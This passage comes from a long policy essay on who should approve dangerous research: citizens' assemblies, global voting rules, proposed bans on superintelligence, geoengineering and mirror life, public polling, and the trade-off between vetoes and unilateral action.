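Weitzman suggested a world assembly in which each country's vote is proportional to its population. The United Nations General Assembly gives each of its 193 members one vote. If a project needs three-quarters of the votes, the choice between these two systems determines which countries can block it.

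If every state has one vote, approval requires 145 votes, so any 49 states can block it. The 49 smallest members have about 30 million people between them, less than half a percent of the world's population. If votes are proportional to population, those states can't block approval, but India and China together can, because they have more than a third of the world's people. The United States, with 4%, would need many allies to block it.

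Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and could disappear as the sea rises. Voting by population would leave it with almost no say over its own survival, while voting by state would give one of its citizens as much weight as roughly 140,000 Indians. The European Union has a milder version of this problem, and for many of its laws it requires the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the population. A world assembly could also require both majorities, though each added requirement makes agreement harder to reach.

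Weitzman could ignore who casts a country's votes, because in his model all its citizens agree. In reality, a government would cast all its country's votes the same way, however divided its people were. Suppose countries with 80% of the world's population vote for a project, each with the support of 60% of its citizens, and everybody in the other countries is opposed. The project would pass the three-quarters test with only 48% of humanity in favour. Some governments would also be voting on behalf of people who have never been able to vote them out.

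Weitzman called his plan naive. Binding international votes have very few precedents, and he had no good answer to why a country would agree to be outvoted. But he thought the plan might be slightly easier to negotiate than emissions cuts, because cooling is so cheap that countries wouldn't first have to argue about who pays.

### Drawing a panel by lot

Another problem with a vote of all humanity is that hardly anyone would study the evidence, because reading a biosafety review takes days and one vote in eight billion will not change the result. In a citizens' assembly, a much smaller group can do this work. Its members hear from experts and question them before judging, whereas an opinion poll records what people think before they hear the evidence.

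A small panel can misrepresent the public by chance. Suppose a project needs three-quarters approval, and 70% of the world would approve it after hearing the evidence. The project should fail, but a purely random panel of 100 people would still approve it about one time in six. With 1,000 people, the chance falls to about 1 in 4,000. The cost of the extra 900 people would be small for a decision about a possible catastrophe.

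In practice the draw isn't purely random, because many people refuse to take part. *Mini-Public Selection* (2023), a policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center, describes the conflict between giving every volunteer a similar chance and getting a panel that resembles the population. Suppose 900 of 1,000 volunteers have a university degree but only half the population does. A panel of 100 that matches the population needs 50 people from each group, so a volunteer with a degree has a 1 in 18 chance of a place and one without has a 1 in 2 chance.

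A world panel of 100 would also leave most countries out. Peru has about 0.4% of the world's people and would get a member in roughly one draw in three. The nurse in Peru would have to accept that strangers from other countries, who had heard the same evidence, could judge the risk on her behalf.

### Landemore and Tang's assembly for AI

The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, want a global assembly to help set the pace of advanced AI. They published the proposal on 23 September 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international slowdown.

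Landemore and Tang argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that none of this ends the race, because each company fears the others and the US and Chinese governments both fear falling behind. They compare the situation to a *stag hunt*, a game theory problem from a story by Rousseau. Hunters who stay together can catch a stag and eat for days. If any of them leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have the stag, so a hunter leaves only out of fear that someone else will.

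A government's choice to slow down depends on how much it trusts its rival to do the same. Suppose, for illustration, that it values a joint slowdown at 4, racing while its rival slows down at 3, a race between both at 2, and slowing down alone at 0. If the chance that the rival will slow down is *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing down is the better choice only when *p* is above two-thirds. Anything that makes each side's restraint easier to see could raise *p* above that level for both governments without forcing either to slow down.

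Landemore and Tang think this requires verification and a witness all sides trust. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with much the same access as employees. But the companies would engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a foreign government has little reason to trust the results. An assembly that reflected humanity's diversity and was independent of the companies and national governments might be easier to trust.

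The argument holds only if governments prefer a joint slowdown to winning the race. If a government values winning at 5 instead of 3, it will race even when it is certain that its rival would slow down, and no witness can change that. The early reactions were discouraging. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and that his adviser David Sacks told the companies they were free to slow down on their own. China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition", partly because Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China. Amodei himself does not want American companies to slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones. A leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated has no reason to prefer a shared slowdown, so an assembly would have to persuade governments that the danger is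 real before it could reassure them that their rivals would slow down too.

An assembly of ordinary people couldn't tell whether a company was secretly training a new model. Inspectors would have to check that, in China as well as in America. The assembly could more plausibly set the thresholds, such as how much risk would be enough to stop a training run, and then publicly ask the inspectors whether anyone had crossed them.

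Landemore and Tang proposed an earlier version of this idea with Andrew Sorota in a 2023 Fortune article, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. The United Nations would have commissioned a global assembly on AI, with members drawn by lot and a governing body balanced between richer and poorer countries.

A month before the September proposal, Landemore suggested a much faster route than assembling a panel from scratch in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. AI companies would use their own chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people, which could produce a draft set of global principles within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online. If time allowed, national assemblies and finally a global one would approve, change or replace it. The first stage would rely on AI companies, though the September assembly is supposed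 to be independent of them.

### What happened to earlier assemblies' results

The largest precedent is the Global Assembly of 2021, which met online around the time of the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow. Its organisers chose 100 locations, with more of them where more people live. Local groups near each location recruited several candidates, and one was chosen by lottery. The members spent nearly 70 hours learning and deliberating, with interpreters and help getting online. They wrote a declaration whose demands included making severe environmental destruction a crime. The UN Secretary-General praised the project, but the governments at the summit had no duty to respond to the declaration, and it had no clear effect on the agreement they reached.

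Supporters responded by trying to make the assembly permanent. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) described the permanent assembly as still being set up, with climate as its first subject and AI as a possible later one. A separate campaign, Citizens' Track on AI, seeks to include assemblies in international talks on AI. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next UN dialogue on AI, and in September it was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies.

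Citizens from many countries can deliberate together. DemocracyNext's *The European Citizens' Assembly* describes four panels in 2021 and 2022, each with 200 people drawn by lot from all 27 EU countries, who worked for about six days in 24 languages. The European Commission has since held more panels to inform its policies, but it still makes the decisions itself.

Technology companies have also consulted the public. Landemore recounts that Meta gathered nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss harassment in virtual reality. She advised an OpenAI programme that funded ten teams to test ways of collecting public views on AI, and says it fell far short of the scale the company's reach could support. Anthropic went further in 2023 by training a model on principles collected from about 1,000 Americans. The model was less biased than the standard one in some areas. Anthropic later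 added one of the public's principles, on disability rights, to the rules for its actual product. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution for Claude in January 2026, with input from some outside experts and the model itself.

National assemblies have had more effect where a government committed itself in advance. Ireland's parliament set up an assembly whose 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion. The constitution could be changed only by referendum, so the final decision went to voters, who agreed in 2018 by about two to one. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but the final decision stayed with the government and parliament. He then rejected some proposals and weakened others, and the assembly's members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

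### Facts, values and a science court

One objection is that ordinary people don't understand virology or machine learning. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post from August 2026, accepts part of this. It argues that assemblies are a poor way to find out what caused a technical incident, partly because the discussion could spread dangerous information. They are also poorly suited to emergencies, which need a fast response from someone with legitimate authority. Assemblies are better at setting standards beforehand and reviewing afterwards what officials did. Cambridge's citizen board had a task of this kind in the 1970s, when it judged the rules for recombinant DNA.

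The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk makes a broader case for public decisions on risky science in her 2021 book *Politics and Expertise*. When scientists are uncertain about a danger, somebody has to decide how much evidence of safety to ask for and what to do if that evidence is missing. Those decisions depend on values, and scientific training doesn't give anyone a special claim to make them.

Pamuk would use a version of the *science court*, which the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed in the 1960s. Kantrowitz wanted scientists to be the judges and to rule only on facts. In Pamuk's version, experts on opposing sides argue their case and question each other in public, and a jury of citizens decides what to do.

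A court like this would have suited the dispute over the Brookhaven collider. Jaffe and his colleagues could have explained why they thought strangelets so unlikely, and Kent why a limit that allowed up to 120 expected deaths was too weak. The jurors would have had to say how small the risk should be before the experiment went ahead, but not to settle the physics. No judge in the collider cases was willing to set that threshold.

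Giving both sides equal time before a citizens' jury can make a fringe view look respectable. Tobacco companies sustained doubts about the dangers of smoking for decades by finding a few scientists to express them. Jurors could be told how many experts hold each view, but someone would have to decide who qualifies as an expert and do the count.

### Who briefs the jury

A panel is easier to influence than an electorate. A company that couldn't bribe or mislead eight billion people might be able to do so with a panel of 100, especially if it writes the briefing papers. The organisers of the Asilomar conference shaped its outcome by keeping biological weapons off the agenda. Supporters of assemblies usually answer that experts on both sides should check the materials and that members should be able to call their own witnesses. These safeguards make open bias harder, but whoever picks the question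 still has a lot of power, because an assembly asked how to make a laboratory safe may never discuss whether to build it.

If chatbots interview the public and summarise the answers, the models' own leanings could end up in the summary. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with survey answers from 88 countries. The models often held more extreme values than the average respondent, and some were more secular or individualist than any society in the survey. Landemore suggests having several models argue with one another and leave a record, then having people check the draft. Neither safeguard is much use unless someone outside the companies can inspect the process. In a May essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Weinberg (2026) judged that democratic institutions did not yet have the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation.

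### Why obey people nobody elected

Voters can't remove members of a panel drawn by lot as they can a bad politician. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of Landemore's book *Politics Without Politicians*, concludes that she tries to rescue democracy by taking the democracy out of it. She would replace elected politicians altogether, which goes much further than an advisory panel, but the complaint applies to any assembly with real power. The nurse in Peru didn't choose its members and can't punish them if they are careless with her life.

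Someone outside the United States would not choose the members of a citizens' assembly, but a fair lottery would at least give her the same chance as anybody else of becoming one. She did not choose the American officials or company directors who decide now either, and she had no chance of becoming one of them.

Landemore also points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. Later correction works less well for dangerous research. Women in many countries waited more than a century for the vote, and giving excluded people a say later is no help if the research has already killed them.

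*AI and Democratic Publics*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, raises a separate concern that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on temporary panels and too little on lasting groups of citizens. An assembly disbands after a few weekends, whereas a trade union or a patients' group can keep asking for years whether a laboratory did what it promised. A permanent assembly would help, and so would giving such groups the right to bring cases to it.

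### Making a decision stick

Somebody has to carry out an assembly's judgment. Landemore doesn't expect her global principles to bind anyone in court. She compares them to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many governments violate but campaigners have used against them for decades. She also expects countries and companies that refuse to take part to lose benefits such as access to joint safety research or favourable deals on chips and computing power.

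Those threats would work best against countries that depend on others for technology. American companies design most of the world's leading AI chips, so it is hard to see who would cut off the United States. Europe has one strong source of leverage in the Dutch company ASML, whose machines every maker of the most advanced chips needs, but using it against the United States would be drastic. Governments that disliked the result could also form a smaller group and go ahead without the rest.

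Some proposals attach the assembly to an institution that already has power. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have suggested replacing OpenAI's appointed board members with a global citizens' assembly, or adding one to the board. Because a board can stop a project, this would give people who take no part in the research real power to decide, but only if OpenAI agreed to the change.

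In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would pick three constitutions for AI models from drafts by companies, research groups and the public. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three, and Frazier thinks few would give up the contracts by refusing. The plan needs no new treaty and no goodwill from rivals. It could give Americans more control over AI, but the council would have no foreign members and would govern how finished models behave, not whether a company may run a dangerous experiment.

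Tang told the website Lawfare in October that assemblies should name at the outset who has to act on their recommendations, according to a summary in Dog Shirt Daily's *Yeah, No*. Tang also wanted AI companies to publish how they handle what the public tells them. The naming rule would have exposed the weakness of the 2021 Global Assembly before it met, since its organisers could not have named anyone. For dangerous research, the most important party to name is usually the host state, because only the host state can outlaw the work. Its government would have to promise to carry out the assembly's recommendations before knowing what they were, and no government seems to have made that promise to a global assembly.

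## The case for a ban until the public agrees

Supporters of a moratorium want governments to stop the most dangerous research now, rather than let it continue while political theorists work out how to run a global assembly. Anyone who wanted to restart the work would first have to get the public's agreement.

### How a moratorium changes the default

Imagine 100 people whom a project could harm. Forty want it to go ahead, 25 want to stop it and 35 have never thought about it. Changing the current policy takes a majority of all 100. The 25 opponents are too few to stop the research if the law allows it by default, and the 40 supporters are too few to lift a ban if the law requires public approval first. The same opinions lead to opposite outcomes because the 35 people without a view don't support a change in either case.

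Most research now goes ahead unless someone stops it. A nurse in Peru who objected to a foreign laboratory's work would have to hear about it, find allies and persuade a government. Under a moratorium, the laboratory would have to do the persuading, and it has more money and a stronger motive. The Cartagena Protocol already gives importing countries this protection, since a government's failure to reply doesn't count as consent to a shipment of modified organisms.

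But a ban also imposes a decision on people who never agreed to it, including patients who would have benefited from the research.

### The October 2025 statement on superintelligence

The best-known proposal of this kind is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and there is "strong public buy-in". The statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised an earlier letter on extinction risk, counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories, along with religious leaders and politicians from the left and the right.

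The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, not just deploying it. A ban on deployment alone would let a company build a superintelligence and keep it in-house, which wouldn't help much if the main fear is losing control of it. But they didn't define which experiments count as development.

Under the statement, the ban should not end before both conditions are met, but it does not have to end afterwards. The statement also doesn't specify who should judge whether they have been met. For now, the first condition is fairly easy to judge. Britain's AI Security Institute recently told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

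### The British bill

On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, written by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban superintelligence in Britain. An earlier draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously harm national security because it can overpower or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed such a system could go to prison for life.

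The draft would restrict a wide range of AI research. It would bar developers from trying to make AI materially better at carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money or designing dangerous technology without human direction. It would also bar them from working on AI that does a substantial share of AI research by itself. A scientist charged with intentionally breaking the ban could not argue in her defense that she meant the work to do good.

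The draft has no clause for ending the ban. Parliament could repeal the ban at any time without having to show that the technology was safe or that the public wanted it.

More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers were considering narrower national security measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November. The bill was unlikely to go much further without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, and it does not seem to have done so.

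Burnham has since proposed a milder measure. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he calls for a "Manchester Compact" among members of the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. It would cover human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. Public confidence is a weaker requirement than public buy-in, because a government can try to win confidence after a company has built the system.

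### The American bill

Later in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause in the House version would generally apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies could not train or modify these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules.

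Officials would therefore end the pause, and only Congress could end the ban. Sanders said that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future", but people outside the United States would have no part in either decision.

The definition may also be too broad. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Some models already on sale arguably do that. Since the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, a strict official could order a company to destroy a product that millions of people use.

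Both versions of the bill were still in committee in early November. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Its prospects should improve, because Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate, and President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

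### Solar geoengineering and mirror life

Campaigners in other fields have asked for similar bans. In 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues published *Solar Geoengineering: The Case for an International Non-Use Agreement*. Governments that joined would not fund development of the technology, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents, deploy it or support it in international bodies. Ordinary climate research could continue.

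Biermann and colleagues thought that the risks were poorly understood and that the prospect of a quick fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions. They also argued that no existing international body could control the technology fairly, especially for poorer countries. Evidence that the particles were safe would not answer that objection. Their proposal sets no test for ending the agreement, so member governments would have to decide when to change or abandon it. African environment ministers called for a non-use agreement in 2023, but no such treaty exists.

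The scientists worried about *mirror life* asked for something narrower. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, and life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Katarzyna Adamala, who had been working towards a mirror cell, and 37 other scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread among people, animals and plants. Nobody can make such an organism yet, and the scientists thought it was at least a decade away.

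Adamala and her colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless compelling evidence showed that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The American government's July 2026 funding ban covers mirror organisms too. Adamala's group did not want to restrict work on individual mirror molecules, which could lead to longer-lasting drugs. Scientists have since disagreed about how close this work should come to making a complete mirror cell, because some of the same tools would help make both the molecules and the cell.

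| Proposal | What it would stop | Who could lift it | Test for lifting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Nobody named | At least scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |
| ControlAI's draft bill | Development and use of superintelligence, and some research leading towards it | Parliament | None |
| US bill: ban | Development and deployment of superintelligence | Congress | None |
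| US bill: pause | Training, changing or newly deploying large AI systems | A new federal department | Full staffing and safety rules |
| Solar non-use agreement | Public funding for development, outdoor tests, patents and deployment | Member governments | None |
| Mirror-life recommendation | Creation of mirror organisms and research with that aim | In practice, scientists and funders | Compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous |

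Only the 2025 statement makes public agreement a condition for lifting the ban. A vote in Parliament or Congress might count as agreement by British or American citizens, but not by anyone else. The mirror-life recommendation gives the public no role.

### Worry and excitement in the polls

When it launched the statement, the Future of Life Institute complained that companies were pursuing dangerous technology without "broad public consent". Several surveys are relevant to this claim, though most were about something else.

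*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reports a poll of American adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published in October 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The other 28% were content with the pace or gave no view. AP-NORC normally questions people from a panel recruited at random, so this is good evidence of what Americans think. But someone who would like AI to arrive in twenty years instead of five could answer "too fast" without wanting a ban.

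In September, Quinnipiac University asked Americans about a more serious danger, that future AI could threaten human survival, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, from Our World in Data, compares five American surveys and finds more negative than positive views in all of them. Still, a person who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and a person who puts it at 20% might both be "somewhat concerned", and they could easily disagree about a ban.

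Opinion differs more between countries. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Ipsos usually questions people online, which leaves out those without internet access, and it warns that its samples in countries such as Peru are more urban, educated or affluent than the population.

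Chad Baum and colleagues found a similar divide in *Public perceptions and support of climate intervention technologies across the Global North and Global South* (2024). They surveyed 30,284 people in 30 countries and 19 languages about ten ways of intervening in the climate, including solar geoengineering. People in the global South were more hopeful about the benefits and more supportive than people in the North. They were also younger and felt more endangered by climate change, which helped to explain the difference. But they worried more that solar geoengineering would divide the risks unfairly between rich and poor countries.

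These results seem to conflict with the African ministers' request for a ban. The ministers may have misjudged their citizens, or their citizens may like the idea of cooling the planet but distrust whoever would control it. Either way, a campaigner in Europe can't assume that people in poorer countries share her wish to stop the technology.

### Support for a ban, and consent

A Future of Life Institute poll of about 2,000 American adults came closer to measuring support for a ban. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% agreed with the statement's position, while 5% supported the status quo. The 64% combined people who wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe with people who wanted none ever.

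That is substantial support, even allowing for a campaign group having written the questions. But almost everyone likes the idea of proof of safety when the question leaves out the drawbacks, such as a later cure for a disease. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll after the November elections, in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. That result is inconclusive too, because some of those voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills.

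None of these surveys measured informed consent. A doctor who enrols a patient in a trial has to explain the risks, check that the patient understands them and accept a refusal, whereas a pollster just reads out a question and records a quick answer. People who told Ipsos that AI excited them hadn't agreed to a risk of extinction, just as those who told Quinnipiac they were concerned hadn't voted for a ban. People who use chatbots have accepted that product, but not the company's next experiment. Most people outside biology have probably never heard of mirror life, so they can hardly have consented to it.

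The public has therefore not agreed, mainly because nobody has properly asked, but that doesn't mean it has refused. Supporters of a moratorium don't need a refusal, because their rule forbids the research until the public agrees. Their opponents can accept every one of these polls and still reject the ban, because they think researchers should be free to carry on when the public hasn't given an answer.

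### The price of waiting

ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, opposed the American bill partly because advanced AI could speed up medical research and cut costs for families. It called these benefits tangible and many of the worst risks speculative.

A rough comparison takes four numbers. Let *L* be the lives the research would save each year, *T* the years of delay, *N* the people a disaster would kill, and *d* the amount by which the delay reduces the chance of disaster. If the benefits arrive late but otherwise unchanged, the delay saves more lives than it costs when:

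*d* × *N* > *L* × *T*

Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year, and a ban delays it by ten years. Over that decade, 10 million people die who would have been saved. If an AI disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive, the ban has to reduce the chance of one by 10 million divided by 8 billion, or 1 in 800, to save as many lives as the delay loses. Mondaq quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Someone who believed him would need the ban to cut that from 10% to just under 9.9%. Someone who put the risk at 1 in 10,000 would oppose the ban even if it removed the danger entirely.

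The imaginary laboratory's project is far less risky, with 100 expected deaths. If its vaccine would save 50 people a year, any ban longer than two years would lead to more deaths than it could prevent, even if the delay made the project perfectly safe.

A defender of the ban can point out that extinction is permanent, whereas research can resume later. That is true, and a good reason for caution about the worst risks, but a ban also causes permanent losses when people die waiting for a treatment.

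The hardest number to estimate is *d*, because waiting reduces the danger only if people use the time well. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, made much the same point against AI companies that wanted to slow down, writing in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing the approach to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat. His argument also applies to a temporary ban. If researchers learn nothing about controlling superintelligence during a ten-year ban, people live ten more years and then face the same risk.

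Some bans make that learning harder. The legal scholar Edward Parson and colleagues, replying to the geoengineering proposal in 2024, worried that it would suppress research governments may need for later decisions. A government facing a deadly heatwave in 2050 might then use the technology anyway, without testing it first. Mirror life raises this problem least. Scientists would lose very little by following the recommendation, because nobody could make a mirror bacterium for years in any case and they can pursue many of the medical benefits through mirror molecules.

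### Who would obey

ITIF also argued that China would not stop developing advanced AI because the United States had. A ban that only careful developers obey could even increase the danger. Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of causing a disaster if it builds superintelligence first, and a careless rival has a 5% chance. If the careful company is 80% likely to win the race, the overall risk is:

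0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%

If the careful company obeys a ban and its rival doesn't, the risk rises to 5%. The ban makes people safer only if there is more than a 64% chance that the rival stops too.

In an essay for Persuasion, Miotti answers that a few suppliers could make almost everyone stop. One manufacturer in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on ASML's machines. The largest data centres use as much power as a small city and show up in satellite images. Countries that signed a treaty could monitor these sites and impose sanctions or export controls on anyone who refused to join.

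This is a serious answer, but companies can evade chip controls. Lau and colleagues describe allegations that a data-centre company in Singapore helped supply restricted chips to China. Miotti also concedes that better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. A ban until the public agrees might have to last much longer than that.

Weapons treaties offer some encouragement. The Labour peer Philip Hunt, who called for an international moratorium in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, notes that 98% of the world's nations have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. That treaty has inspectors, but the Biological Weapons Convention does not, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme after joining it.

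Bloomington, Indiana, faced this problem on a small scale in November 2026. Its council voted 7 to 0 to ban superintelligence, but the mayor, Kerry Thomson, announced that she would veto the ban. According to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026), she asked how the city would identify violations and worried that it might have to monitor private digital activity. Dave Rollo, the councillor who wrote the ban, conceded that nobody could enforce it yet and hoped other cities would follow. ControlAI's draft would give the British government the tools that Bloomington lacked, including surprise inspections and records of who uses large amounts of computing power. Private homes would be exempt from inspection, but the government would still learn a great deal about what companies and universities were doing.

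### Who could certify that the public agrees

Opponents can also say that "strong public buy-in" is too vague to satisfy. A company might produce a poll showing 60% support, and campaigners could reply that strong support means 80%, or that the poll left out Africa. If nobody can say what would count as agreement, the ban is permanent in practice.

The vagueness could also favour the company. Suppose governments settle on two-thirds support in a random poll of 1,000 people, and true support is 64%. A single poll would wrongly show two-thirds support only about 4% of the time. But if supporters could commission a new poll every month, they would have a better than 60% chance of getting that result at least once within two years. They would need it only once, since nobody could reliably undo the creation of a superintelligence.

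Governments could avoid both problems by choosing the question, the required majority and the date in advance, and by forbidding another vote for several years. They could use a referendum or a citizens' assembly instead of a poll. Neither the signatories of the statement nor the sponsors of the two bills have proposed such a procedure. Governments would also need a procedure for establishing scientific consensus, because physicists' agreement in 1999 that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole lasted only two years.

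### Whether a ban protects the companies in front

A pause can help the companies that are already ahead. Under the American bill, a company could apparently keep selling a large model it had already released, but a new competitor could not release its first. Some of the leading companies' support for slowing down might therefore be self-interested.

The pause would also hurt the big AI companies, because they could not train or even modify their own large models, and investors value them largely for what they are expected to build next. They would probably gain more from expensive safety rules that only rich companies can follow than from a pause that stops everyone.

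The permanent ban protects incumbents less than older arms treaties did. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep the bomb while other members gave up the right to build one. Nobody has a mirror bacterium, so a ban would leave no country as the only one with it. The same would be true of superintelligence if nobody has built one. But whoever was ahead when the ban began would keep their chips, staff and unpublished methods, so they would have a good chance of still being ahead when it ended.

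## Whether vetoes prevent harm or block useful research

Any rule for approving risky research can fail by letting a harmful project go ahead or by stopping a good one. Harmful projects are more likely to go ahead if every laboratory can decide for itself, and good ones are more likely to be stopped if every country has a veto. Supporters of vetoes mostly worry about the first error and critics about the second, and simple arithmetic partly supports both concerns.

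### How one optimist decides for everyone

Suppose five teams could each run the same experiment. It would do more harm than good, but each team has a 10% chance of misjudging it as worthwhile. If the teams judge independently, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

If five teams decide independently and each is right 90% of the time, there is a 41% chance that at least one will run the harmful experiment. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of many actors can go ahead alone, whoever most overestimates the benefits decides for everyone, even if nobody is selfish. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a rich Australian landowner, imported one or two dozen rabbits because he thought they would do little harm and provide some hunting. Many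 other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed farmland across large parts of the country.

In the paper's model, each actor's estimate of a project is its true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low. No individual is biased towards action, but the group is, because the highest estimate determines whether the project goes ahead. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) compared this to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less. If a project's true value is one unit below zero and a typical error is also one unit, a single actor has about a 16% chance of going ahead. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is roughly even.

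An actor who knows about the curse can allow for it by asking why all the others might have declined. On the paper's assumptions, when two people are able to act, each should go ahead only if the project looks at least 0.54 units better than doing nothing. With four people, the threshold rises to a full unit. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* looks for an equilibrium in which people who expect a paper to do good publish it only some of the time. But Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could usually manage such calculations, and suggested simpler rules, such as a majority vote among everyone able to act. Letting the tallest person decide would also remove the bias, because tall people are no more optimistic than anyone else.

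Critics reply that people acting alone have done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues conceded that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses that concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues suggested that people in the past were often too deferential, so the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Modern scientists win prizes for originality and may need less of a push. This explanation is plausible but hard to test. The historical record is a poor guide to unlikely catastrophes anyway, because a single disaster could outweigh the benefits of centuries of defiance.

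### How one sceptic can block a good project

The same paper points out that the curse also works in reverse. In a Norse myth, the god Baldr could leave the underworld if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused. Suppose 193 states each have a veto over a project that really would do more good than harm, and each has a 1% chance of refusing it by mistake. The chance that at least one refuses is:

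1 − 0.99¹⁹³ ≈ 0.86

If each of about 195 governments could veto a project, and each independently misjudged 1% of good projects, together they would block 86% of good projects. This figure counts only honest mistakes, and some governments would also use their veto to bargain for something else.

The next table compares three rules for five independent judges, each with a 10% chance of misjudging any project, good or harmful.

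| Rule | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a good project stops |
|---|---|---|
| Any one judge can start it | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one judge can stop it | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority vote looks best unless a harmful project does far more damage than a good project does good. Suppose half of all proposals are harmful. Replacing the majority vote with a veto removes nearly all of a 0.9% chance of harm but adds 40 percentage points to the chance of losing a good project. The veto is then the better rule only if a harmful project does at least about 47 times as much damage as a good project does good. If nine in ten proposals are good, that threshold rises to about 420 times.

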